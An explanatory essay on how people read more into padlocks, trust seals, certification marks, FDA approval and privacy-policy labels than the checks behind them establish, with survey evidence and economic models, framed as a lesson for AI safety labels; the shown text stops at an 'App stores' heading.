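# How people overread padlocks, seals and other partial assurances, and what this means for AI safety labels

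## What padlocks, seals and approvals certify

An assurance signal is a sign, mark, grade or phrase that an organisation uses to tell people that something has passed a check. Examples include the padlock in a web browser, the privacy badge on an online shop, the organic mark on a carton of milk, a regulator's approval of a drug and, less obviously, an app's presence in an official store. The organisation that grants or displays the signal is its issuer. Every such check has a limited scope, and people often believe it established more than it did. Computer scientists have studied this misreading of the padlock since the early 2000s, and consumer researchers have looked for it in food labels and product marks. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers and outside testers publish safety results for AI models, and some organisations reduce these results to a grade or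 a label.

### A phishing site with a padlock

Phishing is the theft of passwords or other private data through a website or message that imitates a real one. A thief who wants the passwords of a bank's customers might register a domain name that looks like the bank's, copy the bank's login page onto it, and apply to a certification authority for a certificate, a small signed file that browsers require to open an encrypted connection without a warning. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) reports that before 2016 there were only a few commercial authorities, and applicants had to pay them. Automated authorities such as the non-profit Let's Encrypt now issue certificates very cheaply or for nothing.

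The CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* says that for a certificate naming only a domain, the certification authority confirms only that the applicant registered the domain name or controls it. (The Forum is a voluntary association of certification authorities and browser makers.) Software can do this alone. For example, the authority sends the applicant a random value and then looks for that value on the website or in the domain's records. A thief who has registered a lookalike domain can pass this check without lying, because the thief does control that domain.

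A customer of the bank follows a link in an email. The thief's server presents its certificate, and the browser checks that it matches the domain name, that an authority the browser trusts has signed it, and that it has not expired, as *Reinforcing bad behaviour* (Stebila, 2010) describes. The certificate ties the domain name to a public key, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser and server then agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt everything they exchange. This is HTTPS, and a browser that uses padlocks now displays one. Microsoft tells users of its Edge browser to look for it beside the address. Every component works as designed when the customer types the password. Nobody on the same wireless network can read or alter it on its way to the thief's server, which decrypts it.

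APWG (2026), an industry association that tracks phishing, counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026. According to Google, quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and therefore display the lock.

A signal's certified claim is what the check behind it actually established. For the padlock, according to a Google passage reprinted by Chrome Unboxed, the claim is that the browser and the site have a secure channel on which third parties can neither eavesdrop nor tamper. The certificate contributes even less. Aas (2015), writing as head of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a domain certificate asserts that a public key belongs to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it".

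Aas thought certificate authorities were badly placed to certify more than they do. They do not monitor what a site publishes after issuing its certificate, and a page can change much faster than they can issue and revoke certificates. A strict authority also achieves little while a lax one exists, since attackers can choose which to use. Until January 2019, Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, as a concession to people who expected it to. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, place more responsibility on the authorities. They posed as a phisher, applied for certificates and then reported their own certificates for abuse. The authorities failed to catch suspicious domain names and rarely revoked certificates, and the researchers consider this laxity one of the main contributors to the growth of encrypted phishing.

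The industry's rules at that time called for extra verification of "High Risk Certificate Requests". The definition of that term in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* mentions names at higher risk of phishing. On 2 December 2026 the Forum released a revision entitled "Remove High Risk language from TLS BR and EVG". This moved the rules towards Aas's position and brought certificates closer to certifying only control of a domain.

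Even that claim may be out of date, because a padlock can rely on a domain check made more than a year earlier. A certificate authority may currently use a check up to 200 days old, and the certificate it issues may last another 200 days. By March 2029, these limits will fall in stages to 10 days for the check and 47 days for the certificate.

Some padlocks certify nothing, because any website can put a picture of a lock on its own page without a browser having checked anything. Stebila visited 125 popular sites in 2009 and found that about one in five displayed such a picture, some of them on pages without encryption. Among the banks in the sample, 70 per cent displayed one.

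### The certified claims of other signals

An extended validation certificate also identifies the organisation behind a site. Before issuing one, the certification authority verifies the legal entity, including its registration and place of business, and the applicant pays more than for an ordinary certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) state that the certificate concerns the holder's identity, not its behaviour, and offers no assurance that the holder obeys the law, deals honestly, or is "safe" to do business with. But the guidelines also list helping to "establish the legitimacy of a business" among the certificate's purposes, which encourages roughly the inference that the disclaimer rules out. Knowing the legal name may not help much either, since one site in Stebila's sample had a certificate in the name of "Various Inc."

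Trust seals are badges that an outside company grants to a website, normally for a fee paid by the site's owner. A privacy seal certifies that the site's data practices met the seal company's rules at its last review, often months ago. A security seal typically certifies that an automated scan, which may run daily, found none of the known weaknesses it looks for. Neither seal certifies that a seller will deliver what customers order.

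Certification marks mostly concern how a product was made or traded. The organic mark covers production methods but not nutrition. An accredited certifier, paid by the farm, inspects the farm and its records before certification and about once a year afterwards. A fair trade mark covers matters such as prices and working conditions. Auditors visit producers and traders, who pay fees to take part.

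The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug when its reviewers conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use in a stated group of patients. They decide before the drug goes on sale, largely from trials that the manufacturer ran and paid for, and the manufacturer's fees cover much of the cost of the review. An approved drug can still have serious side effects, and it may not work better than an older one.

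In app store review, the store's own staff and software check each version a developer submits against the store's written rules, usually before publication. Approval certifies that they found no disqualifying breach in what they saw. An app that fetches new content from its developer's server can behave differently after approval. Developers pay to register, and the store takes a share of many sales, so it earns money from the apps it approves.

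An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The result certifies how one version of the model, with particular instructions and tools, performed on a specific set of tasks. The developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute runs the test, commonly in the weeks before release. Developers pay for their own testing and often for the outside evaluator's, while governments fund their institutes. A model that fails to help with a dangerous task during the test may still succeed with better prompting or after someone modifies it.

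### Overreading

The inferred claim is what a person concludes on seeing a signal. Overreading means inferring a claim that is broader than the certified claim and that the signal does not support. The bank's customer who takes the padlock to mean that the bank runs the page has overread it. Issuers can also switch between the two claims in their own descriptions. Microsoft tells Edge users that the connection icon helps them judge whether they "can safely send and receive information from the site", and a sentence later explains that the icon concerns interception by an attacker. A password sent to a thief's site can be protected from interception, but sending it there is not safe.

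People can also overlook or distrust a signal, and these problems call for different remedies than overreading does. A visitor who never looks at the address bar infers nothing from the padlock. A shopper who suspects the farm behind an organic mark of cheating believes less than the certifier established. Making a signal larger may help the inattentive visitor, but more people will then read too much into it.

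Overreading is harder to distinguish from sensible statistical reasoning. A person may know exactly what a mark certifies and still expect marked things to be better on average, because careful firms are more likely to get the mark. Whether this is right depends on which firms carry the mark, and that can vary even when the check behind it is identical. Imagine 1,000 unfamiliar online shops, ten of them fraudulent, and a mark that 900 of the 990 honest shops carry. If one fraudulent shop also carries it, a customer who picks a marked shop at random has a 1 in 901 chance of choosing a fraudulent one, compared with 1 in 100 among all the shops. If nine fraudulent shops carry it, the chance is 9 in 909, or almost exactly 1 in 100, so choosing a marked shop barely lowers the risk.

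This is why the definition has its second condition. Inferring more than a signal certifies is a mistake only when the signal gives no adequate reason to believe the inferred claim. Inferring from a padlock that a site is honest seems to have become a mistake, even though the padlock still certifies the same thing. When certificates cost money and few phishers obtained them, the padlock was some evidence of an honest site. It stopped being evidence once nearly all phishing sites had one, but people could easily have kept the habit of trusting it.

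*It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 American users of Google Chrome by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, divides readers of a signal into three groups. Exact readers (11 per cent) infer only the certified claim. Adders (59 per cent) infer the certified claim and something more, for instance that the connection is private and that the shop is honest. Substituters (30 per cent) miss the certified claim and infer something else, for instance that the padlock means protection from phishing, without knowing that it concerns the connection.

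Adders and substituters both overread when the signal does not support their extra belief, but they lack different information. The words "connection encrypted" beside a padlock would give a substituter the missing fact. An adder already knows that fact and would need to be told what the padlock does not cover, for example that nobody has checked who runs the site. A qualifier, meaning words beside a signal that limit it to what the issuer checked, might therefore correct one group but not the other.

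### What each kind of study can measure

To show that people overread a signal, a researcher needs to know what the signal certifies, which is usually set out in the issuer's own rules, and what people infer from it. Surveys and interviews measure the inference most directly, because respondents say what they think the signal means. They are weaker on how often people draw on that belief, because the question itself draws attention to the signal. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warn that their respondents may have thought about the padlock more than they would while shopping.

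Experiments on judgement also measure belief, but indirectly. Researchers show one group a product with a mark and another group the same product without it, then ask both about qualities the mark does not cover, such as the calories in an organic biscuit. If participants are assigned at random, any difference between the groups must come from the mark or from chance. Because participants do not have to explain what the mark means, researchers can detect impressions that people would never put into words. But some of the difference may reflect a sensible expectation about how marked products differ on average, so researchers need outside facts about those products to tell whether people are overreading the mark.

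Studies of behaviour measure what people choose, such as whether they enter a password when the padlock is missing or buy more from a shop with a seal. These studies come closest to measuring the harm that makes overreading worth studying, but different beliefs can lead to the same choice. A customer who buys from a shop with a seal may have overread the seal, may have understood it correctly and cared about privacy, or may just have liked the page. A customer who ignores the seal may still understand what it certifies.

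Asking users cannot show whether the sites and apps that carry a signal are actually safe. Researchers have to examine the sites and apps themselves, by testing sealed websites for weaknesses, looking for malicious software among approved apps or, as Kim and colleagues did, matching lists of known phishing sites against public logs of certificates. Such work can show whether a broad inference from the signal is likely to be correct. But a finding that sites with a signal are no safer than sites without one would not show whether any visitor had believed otherwise.

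## Why a narrow assurance might be taken as a broad one

A customer might trust a fake bank page because of its padlock for several reasons. Years of browsing may have taught the customer that sites with padlocks are honest. The customer may assume that a browser would show a lock beside a login form only if it were relevant to the decision to log in. Or the lock may make the whole page look respectable. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, but they imply different things about how people will read unfamiliar signals and whether a short explanation would help. Economists have also asked why issuers grant signals that certify so little.

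### Learning from experience

People can learn what usually goes with a signal without knowing what it certifies. Whether the lesson is sound depends on a condition that the economist Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it carries the signal. Then

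P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

The signal should raise a visitor's trust only if P(t | s) is greater than P(t), the probability that the visitor would have assigned without it. That requires P(s | t) to be greater than the expression in square brackets. The bracketed expression is an average of the rates at which trustworthy and untrustworthy sites carry the signal, weighted by how common each kind of site is. The first rate exceeds this average exactly when it exceeds the second:

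P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

For a signal to be evidence that a site is trustworthy, trustworthy sites must carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. This can be true whatever the issuer checked, so even a signal that certifies something trivial can be good evidence of honesty if fraudsters seldom bother to get it.

An invented example shows how much the padlock's loss of value could matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites are fraudulent. In an early period, 60 per cent of the honest sites and 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones have a padlock, which makes 5,940 honest sites and 10 fraudulent ones. The chance of fraud is then about 0.17 per cent at a site with a padlock and about 2.2 per cent at a site without one. In a later period, 98 per cent of both kinds have a padlock, so 98 of the 9,800 padlocked sites are fraudulent. The chance of fraud at a padlocked site is then 1 per cent, the same as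 the rate across all sites. Someone who still judged padlocked sites by the early period would underestimate the risk about sixfold.

That person might not learn of the mistake quickly from experience. In the later period 99 per cent of padlocked sites are still honest, so more than a third of people who visited 100 of them at random would meet no fraud. Those who did meet fraud might never trace a stolen password to the page where they typed it.

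The condition can also fail when everyone is telling the truth. *False Modesty*, a paper on why people withhold good news about themselves, counted how many university teachers used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting. At universities that grant doctorates, 6 of 128 did, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. A caller who took a title to mean that the teacher worked at a doctoral university would have been wrong about 33 of the 39 teachers who used one.

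### Conversational inference

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to serve its purpose, including by being informative enough, based on adequate evidence and relevant. These expectations let a speaker convey more than the words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist mentions having run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so it implies this without stating it. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, people work out implicatures all the time, mostly without being aware of it.

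A customer about to log in to a website wants to know whether it is safe, and sees a lock next to the address. If the customer assumes the lock is there to help with that decision, a lock that only indicates encryption seems oddly unhelpful, so the customer infers something more useful, such as that the site is safe. Grice thought people make similar assumptions outside conversation. For example, someone mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand them a good book.

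The customer's reasoning would be sensible if somebody had chosen to display the lock for this decision, but the browser displays it on any encrypted page. A shop that puts a privacy seal beside its payment button is closer to Grice's speaker, because its owner chose where the seal would appear. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks one of the expectations is liable to mislead, and a shop owner who knows that the seal has nothing to do with delivery or refunds is liable to mislead customers in much the same way.

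Conversational inference can also make people trust a narrow assurance less. Grice imagined a teacher whose reference for a philosophy candidate mentions only excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it. A shopper might similarly doubt a shop's honesty if they believed a seal company had examined it but saw that the seal vouched only for the privacy policy. The inference depends on what the reader thinks the issuer knows. Few shoppers have any idea what a seal company examined, which may be why they don't usually become suspicious.

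### Halo effects and easier questions

Readers may not reason about the issuer at all. In Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977), 118 students watched an interview with a college instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw the instructor give friendly answers, and half saw the same person give cold ones, such as that students needed weekly quizzes because nobody could trust them to do the reading. Most of the first group found the instructor's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the second found them irritating. The second group also rated the accent worse. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference came from what the instructor said.

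Most of the students asked denied that their liking for the instructor had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that the accent and appearance had made them like the instructor less. People who overread a signal may be equally unreliable when explaining in a survey why they trusted a site.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish this result from a weaker halo effect, in which people guess that a person they like has other good qualities they cannot observe. Overreading a padlock or a seal needs only the weaker effect, because a customer cannot see whether a shop is honest. Shoppers would show the stronger effect if they thought a biscuit labelled organic tasted better than an identical one without the label.

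In the online text of a Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman (2018) describes attribute substitution, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. This could produce halo effects, among other things. Asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year, someone may in effect report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. In one experiment, graduate students read a sketch of a tidy, unsociable student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Another group ranked the fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. The average rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97), even though the researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields and had told the first group that it was based on dubious tests.

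People looking at a web page can't easily tell whether the shop is honest, but a lock or a shield makes it easy to judge whether the page looks secure. On this account, customers may let the easier judgment stand in for the harder one, even if they have no false beliefs about what the padlock certifies. Someone could define encryption correctly in a survey and still feel safer on a thief's page because it has a padlock.

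### Why issuers sell weak signals

A seal company earns a fee when it certifies a site and, as Edelman points out, nothing when it refuses. Stricter rules would discourage applications and renewals. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

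A certifier can earn more from a seal that carries no information about quality than from one that reveals it, as a small invented market shows. Three sellers each have one item, and buyers would value the items at $0, $50 and $100 if they could see the quality, which only the sellers can. The certifier grants the same seal to all three. Buyers know this and pay $50, the average value, for a sealed item. They presume that any item without a seal is the worthless one, so a seller who refuses the seal gets nothing. Each seller will therefore pay almost $50 for it, and the certifier collects almost $150. If the certifier instead published the exact value of each item and charged everyone the same fee, the seller of the worthless item would not pay. The certifier could then collect at most $100, by charging the other two $50 each.

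*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows why the flat fee matters here. If the certifier could charge nothing for the lowest certificate, $50 for the middle one and $100 for the highest, it would collect $150 while telling buyers everything. But fees that rise with the result tempt a certifier to award better results than applicants deserve. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed such fees for inflated credit ratings and proposed flat ones, which in this model would leave buyers with less information.

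Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This seems to conflict with Aas's remark that a strict certificate authority achieves little while attackers can go to a lax one. The difference is probably that buyers in Lizzeri's market can tell who issued a certificate. A browser displays the same padlock for every authority, so a strict authority cannot win customers' trust by being strict.

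A certifier that isn't greedy may still choose a coarse pass mark. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that the public can learn more from a coarse grade than from an exact score, because middling firms that would not pay to publish a mediocre score will apply for a simple pass. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) finds that an institution that wants only to make the system efficient should merge the lowest grades, because applicants spend money trying to get each additional grade, and distinguishing between nearly equal applicants at the bottom helps the audience little.

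But the buyers in these models know the pass mark and discount the certificate accordingly. The models explain why a signal may certify little, but not why anyone would think it certifies more. They also imply that a worthless certificate would be hard to sustain in an ordinary web market, where customers do not assume that every shop without a seal is the worst one. Customers would learn to ignore the seal, shops would stop paying for it, and the seal company would close. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars have usually relied on a similar argument, that certifiers remain reliable because they need their reputations to stay in business.

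One reason Edelman gives for the survival of weak seals is that some users may be slow learners, who judge a seal by the sites that carried it in earlier periods. If a seal company begins with reputable members, their good conduct builds trust that less reputable sites can exploit until users catch up. Edelman thinks this matches the history of TRUSTe, a privacy seal company that began with trustworthy firms hoping to avoid regulation and only later certified sites with more controversial practices. If users do learn slowly, sites carrying a seal should become less trustworthy on average as the seal ages, and Edelman's data on TRUSTe members fit this prediction.

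Other users may never learn, and a site can profit from a seal even if only a few of them respond to it. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year when Edelman wrote. A hypothetical shop with 100,000 visitors a year and a $20 profit on each order would recover that fee from 400 additional orders, so it could profit from a worthless seal even if 99.5 per cent of its visitors ignored it.

### Telling the explanations apart

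Researchers could test these explanations with an invented signal, such as a blue hexagon beside the payment button of an imaginary shop. People who judge each signal only by their experience with it should infer nothing from the hexagon. If they instead carry over what they learned from other signals, they should trust a hexagon containing a lock more than a plain one. The slow-learner model also cannot explain trust in a new mark, because it assumes the mark once deserved trust. The idea that some users are naive is consistent with such trust, but it assumes the mistake without explaining it.

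Conversational inference and the halo effect could both lead participants to overread the hexagon when they first see it, though under different conditions. If participants are working out why somebody showed them the hexagon, its position should matter, and they should infer less once they learn that software puts it on every page. Their inferences should also stay close to the decision they face, such as whether to pay. The halo effect could also make participants expect better of things irrelevant to that decision, such as how well the shop's furniture is made.

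If learning explains why people overread the padlock, then, other things being equal, people who started browsing when few phishing sites had padlocks should trust it more than people who started later. Neither of the other psychological accounts gives a reason to expect this difference. It would be hard to test because the two groups also differ in age.

The accounts also differ on qualifiers. A speaker can easily withdraw an implicature, as the passer-by could have done by adding that the garage might be shut. If customers overread a padlock through conversational inference, the words "nobody has checked who runs this site" should remove most of the error in those who read them. But Grice allowed that an implicature might in time become part of an expression's ordinary meaning, although claiming so in a given case would need special justification. If a lock has come to mean "safe", the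 qualifier contradicts the lock, and readers may not know which to believe. A failed qualifier would therefore count against the conversational account without refuting it. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, likewise warns that implicatures are typically easy to cancel, but that this is not a fail-safe test for them.

A qualifier about what the issuer checked should do little to change the minds of people who have learned from experience to trust the padlock. Their trust isn't based on what the check covered, so hearing that it covers only encryption gives them no reason to think that padlocked sites have become more dangerous. They need to hear about the sites themselves, for example that nearly all phishing pages now have a padlock too.

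Kahneman's account suggests a partial remedy for the halo effect and attribute substitution. People who notice that they have answered the wrong question correct themselves, but they usually start from their first impression and adjust too little. Time pressure and a second task make correction less likely, and a customer at a checkout often has both. A qualifier may work better if it gives people a reason to discard the impression instead of adjusting it. Kahneman reports that people can override an intuitive judgement when a rule they accept comes to mind early enough, which suggests putting the qualifier where customers will read it before they form the impression.

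An issuer has a reason to keep a seal's qualifiers out of sight, because an effective qualifier would make the seal less valuable to the untrustworthy sites that pay for it. TRUSTe's seal appeared on registration and checkout pages, but Edelman notes that TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

### When a broad reading is reasonable

Reading more into a signal than it certifies is reasonable when the Bayes condition holds for the broader claim, meaning that the signal is more common when the claim is true than when it is false. The condition has to hold among the sites the reader is dealing with. Padlocks might be more common on honest sites than on fraudulent ones across the whole web, yet equally common on both among sites people reach through unexpected emails. The condition also has to hold now, and it no longer seems to hold for the padlock.

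Even then, the reader's confidence should match the strength of the evidence. In the early period of the invented example, a visitor was right to feel about six times safer at a padlocked site, but would have been overreading the padlock if they felt certain it was safe, because 10 padlocked sites were fraudulent.

Halo research has the same problem, because good qualities sometimes do go together. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which participants watched videotapes of people and rated their qualities. The true correlation between those qualities varied across the tapes. The results suggested that participants overestimated the correlation only when it was small, but that their ratings hardly responded to it unless the differences were extreme. If shoppers do the same, they will generalise from a mark about as readily in markets where this is unjustified as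 in those where it is justified.

*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* concludes that researchers have not been able to separate real halo from illusory halo, and proposes that applied studies stop using halo measures as outcomes for now. Customers seldom have the independent information about sites or products that they would need to tell the two apart, and Edelman notes that seal companies mostly lack it too.

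## What people say the signals mean

When researchers ask people what an assurance signal means, many say it covers more than the issuer checked. The proportion depends on the signal, but also on the wording of the question and how strictly the researchers mark the answers.

### The padlock

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues, who worked at Google, recruited 1,880 respondents through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Respondents looked at a still image of an unfamiliar online shop and imagined wondering whether it was safe to order plants there. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to see the usual padlock, a neutral "tune" icon that resembles two slider switches, or no icon in the browser's address bar. Respondents then rated the shop, explained their rating in their own words and marked where they would click to find out more. Next they saw the information panel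 that Chrome opens when a user clicks the icon. Finally, the researchers showed everyone a padlock and asked them to tick its meanings in a list.

The most popular answer, at 74 per cent, was "the website is secure". Seventy per cent ticked that the connection was secure, and 51 per cent that it was safe to enter data on the site. These answers split respondents into exact readers (11 per cent), adders (59 per cent) and substituters (30 per cent). Adders recognised the certified claim but still overread the padlock.

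The order of the questions may have made participants look better informed than they were. A few minutes earlier they had read a panel stating that the connection was secure, and some of the 70 per cent may have been repeating it.

The icon also affected what people said they would do. With the padlock, 74 per cent agreed that they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53 per cent with the tune icon and 50 per cent with no icon. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and since the researchers assigned the icons at random, the icons must have caused them. But they do not measure overreading. For a Chrome user at the time, a page without a padlock was normally unencrypted, so even someone who understood the padlock exactly had a good reason to hesitate before typing in a card number. The shop was also legitimate, so people who continued with their order were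 not making a mistake, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether a padlock makes people readier to buy from a fraudulent shop.

Other comparisons in the study show larger differences but deserve less weight, because respondents were not assigned to notice the padlock. When it was present, 44 per cent of respondents mentioned it in explaining their rating. Of these, 89 per cent would have continued with the order, compared with 63 per cent of those who did not mention it. When there was no icon, about a quarter of respondents mentioned its absence, and only 17 per cent of them would have continued, compared with 61 per cent of the others. Someone who already liked the shop may have looked for a reason and found the padlock, and the people who noticed that it was missing may already have been unusually cautious.

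Among respondents who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share who would continue rose to 78 per cent after they saw the information panel, from 17 per cent in the group with no icon and 21 per cent in the group with the tune icon. Perhaps they had doubted only the encryption, and the panel settled that doubt. Or they may have read "connection is secure" as broadly as other people read the padlock, in which case precise wording did not prevent the error. The researchers did not ask what respondents took the panel to mean, and no comparison group rated the shop twice without seeing the panel.

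Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* describes a 2023 survey of 528 web users aged 18 to 86, more than half of whom had a university degree. The researchers asked whether they knew what the padlock in Chrome represented. Of the 463 who responded, 63 per cent said they knew or thought they knew, but only 7 per cent of all 463 gave the right meaning. Even if all the right answers came from people who claimed to know, nearly nine in ten of that group were wrong. Some said the padlock meant a site was free of viruses and suspicious links, and others said it meant the site was "genuine" or "trustworthy". In autumn 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with the tune icon.

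### Drug approval

*FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) summarises a nationally representative survey of 1,744 adults by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More than half of respondents understood that FDA approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but only 25.1 per cent understood that an approved drug will not necessarily help most of the people who use it. For example, the FDA could reasonably approve a drug that prevents a heart attack in two of every hundred people who take it and has only mild side effects, although the other 98 would gain nothing.

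Fewer people accept stronger claims. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial of drug information, more than a third of participants thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In the FDA's survey, 17.5 per cent thought an approved drug would cure the condition it was prescribed for. People therefore differ a good deal in how much they overread approval, and a single percentage for "misunderstanding" doesn't show these differences.

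Some respondents also credited the FDA with checks it does not make. According to Brennan, 69.3 per cent thought that it approves all over-the-counter drugs, 24.9 per cent that it approves dietary supplements, and 31 per cent that it approves drug advertisements aimed at consumers. These people may understand what approval certifies, but they wrongly assume that a product has it, perhaps because they know that the agency regulates the product in some way.

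For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer for an average of 53 minutes. Many took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweighed its risks or that it was "safe and effective". Others thought it meant that a drug helped most people, or that it was at least as good as the standard treatment. One expected an approved drug to have fewer side effects than existing cancer drugs. Some were sceptical, including a woman who did not believe that every approved drug was right for her.

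The optimistic readings go well beyond the evidence for the drugs. Forrest and colleagues report that the FDA approved 42 uses of breast cancer drugs over two decades. For 41 per cent of these uses, studies have shown that patients live longer, by a median of 2.8 months. Few of the women knew that the FDA has different approval pathways, some of which require less evidence at the time of approval. The researchers recruited the women through support organisations, whose members may know more than other patients. Also, 30 interviews cannot show how common each reading is.

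These women often dealt with uncertainty by trusting their doctors, and one said that if her doctor was confident, she would be too. That helps only if the doctor understands what approval certifies. In 2016, according to The People's Pharmacy, more than two thirds of physicians wrongly believed that a drug must be about as effective as other approved drugs to get FDA approval.

Pharmacists did better on this question. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, surveyed 226 American pharmacists in clinical practice. Of the 212 who answered the questions on approval, 91 per cent knew that approval generally means the benefits outweigh the harms, but 42 per cent shared the physicians' mistake. Only 9.6 per cent of the pharmacists invited took part, and those interested in drug regulation may have been the most likely to reply.

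Herink and colleagues also asked about the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation, which gives the developers of promising drugs extra guidance and a faster review. A drug can qualify on preliminary evidence that it may be substantially better than existing treatments. Two thirds of the pharmacists knew that preliminary evidence was enough, yet 63 per cent were fairly or very certain that an approved breakthrough drug is a major advance. At least 62 of the 212 pharmacists must therefore have known how little evidence the designation requires and still been confident that it marked a major advance.

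Some of this confidence is justified. Breakthrough designation is associated with larger gains in survival, as Forrest and colleagues note, so pharmacists have reason to expect more of these drugs on average. But an average advantage does not justify certainty that such drugs are generally major advances, and the pharmacists may have relied on the ordinary meaning of the word "breakthrough" when they answered.

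In a final question, the pharmacists chose between two imaginary drugs for a serious illness with no effective treatment. One was an "FDA-designated 'breakthrough' drug". The other had promising early results but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. The second description is roughly what the designation means, but 88.5 per cent chose the breakthrough drug. Herink and colleagues acknowledge that the question posed a false dilemma. It included a limitation for only one drug, so a pharmacist could reasonably have assumed that the breakthrough drug had stronger evidence.

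### Privacy policies

A privacy policy describes how a website or company collects, uses and shares personal data. Having one guarantees very little, since no outside body has to check a policy before a site posts it, and many policies state that the company may share or sell data. The words "privacy policy" at the bottom of a page still reassure people who see the link and never click on it.

*Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compiles six surveys of American internet users. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication ran five of them, and the Pew Research Center ran the other. Each survey included a false statement about what it means for a site or company to have a privacy policy. The table gives the share of people who accepted the statement, leaving out anyone who was unsure or did not answer.

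| Year | Survey | What the policy supposedly means | People who answered | Accepted the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Annenberg | The site will not share my information | 1,155 | 59% |
| 2005 | Annenberg | The site will not share my information | 1,257 | 71% |
| 2009 | Annenberg | The site cannot share my information without permission | 842 | 73% |
| 2012 | Annenberg | The site cannot share my information without permission | 1,228 | 65% |
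| 2014 | Pew | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 1,034 | 54% |
| 2015 | Annenberg | The site will not share my information without permission | 1,399 | 63% |

The last three Annenberg surveys used nearly the same statement, and Turow and colleagues find a statistically significant decline in wrong answers, from 73 to 65 to 63 per cent. But these figures leave out people who were unsure, and their number varied from year to year. As a share of the full samples (1,000, 1,503 and 1,506 people), wrong answers fell from about 62 per cent in 2009 to 53 per cent in 2012, then rose to 58 per cent in 2015. Right answers rose throughout, from about 22 to 28 to 35 per cent. People seem to have become better informed over these years, but between 2012 and 2015 they also became less willing to admit that they were unsure.

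The same adjustment matters less for the Pew survey. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don’t know what a privacy policy is* gives figures for the whole sample, of whom 52 per cent answered wrongly, 44 per cent answered correctly and 3 per cent gave no answer. In an interview for that article, Turow suggested that many people never read privacy policies and only look at the label, which sounds like a promise to protect privacy.

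More recently, the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reported that 56 per cent of adults do not understand the term. That figure comes from a true/false quiz in late 2022 that also let people say they did not know. It may therefore include people who were unsure as well as those who were mistaken, and it does not show whether the misreading has become less common since 2015.

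Men, people with more education and people earning at least $100,000 a year were more likely to answer correctly in the surveys from 2009 to 2015. Age made no clear difference, which counts slightly against the idea that people would stop overreading the label if they were more used to the web.

People who misread the label were also more satisfied with the law. In 2012, 62 per cent of them agreed that existing laws and practices gave consumers' privacy reasonable protection, compared with 40 per cent of those who read it correctly. The figures for 2009 were similar. Turow and colleagues think that misplaced confidence in the label may affect what people want from government. People's beliefs about the law could also affect how they read the label, because someone who assumes that the law forbids companies to share data is likely to expect a privacy policy to say so.

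Turow and colleagues call for media literacy programmes. More directly, they propose that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could reserve the term "privacy policy" for sites that do not share data without permission. Other sites would use a title such as "what we do with your information". This would make the label match what most people already believe it means.

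### App stores

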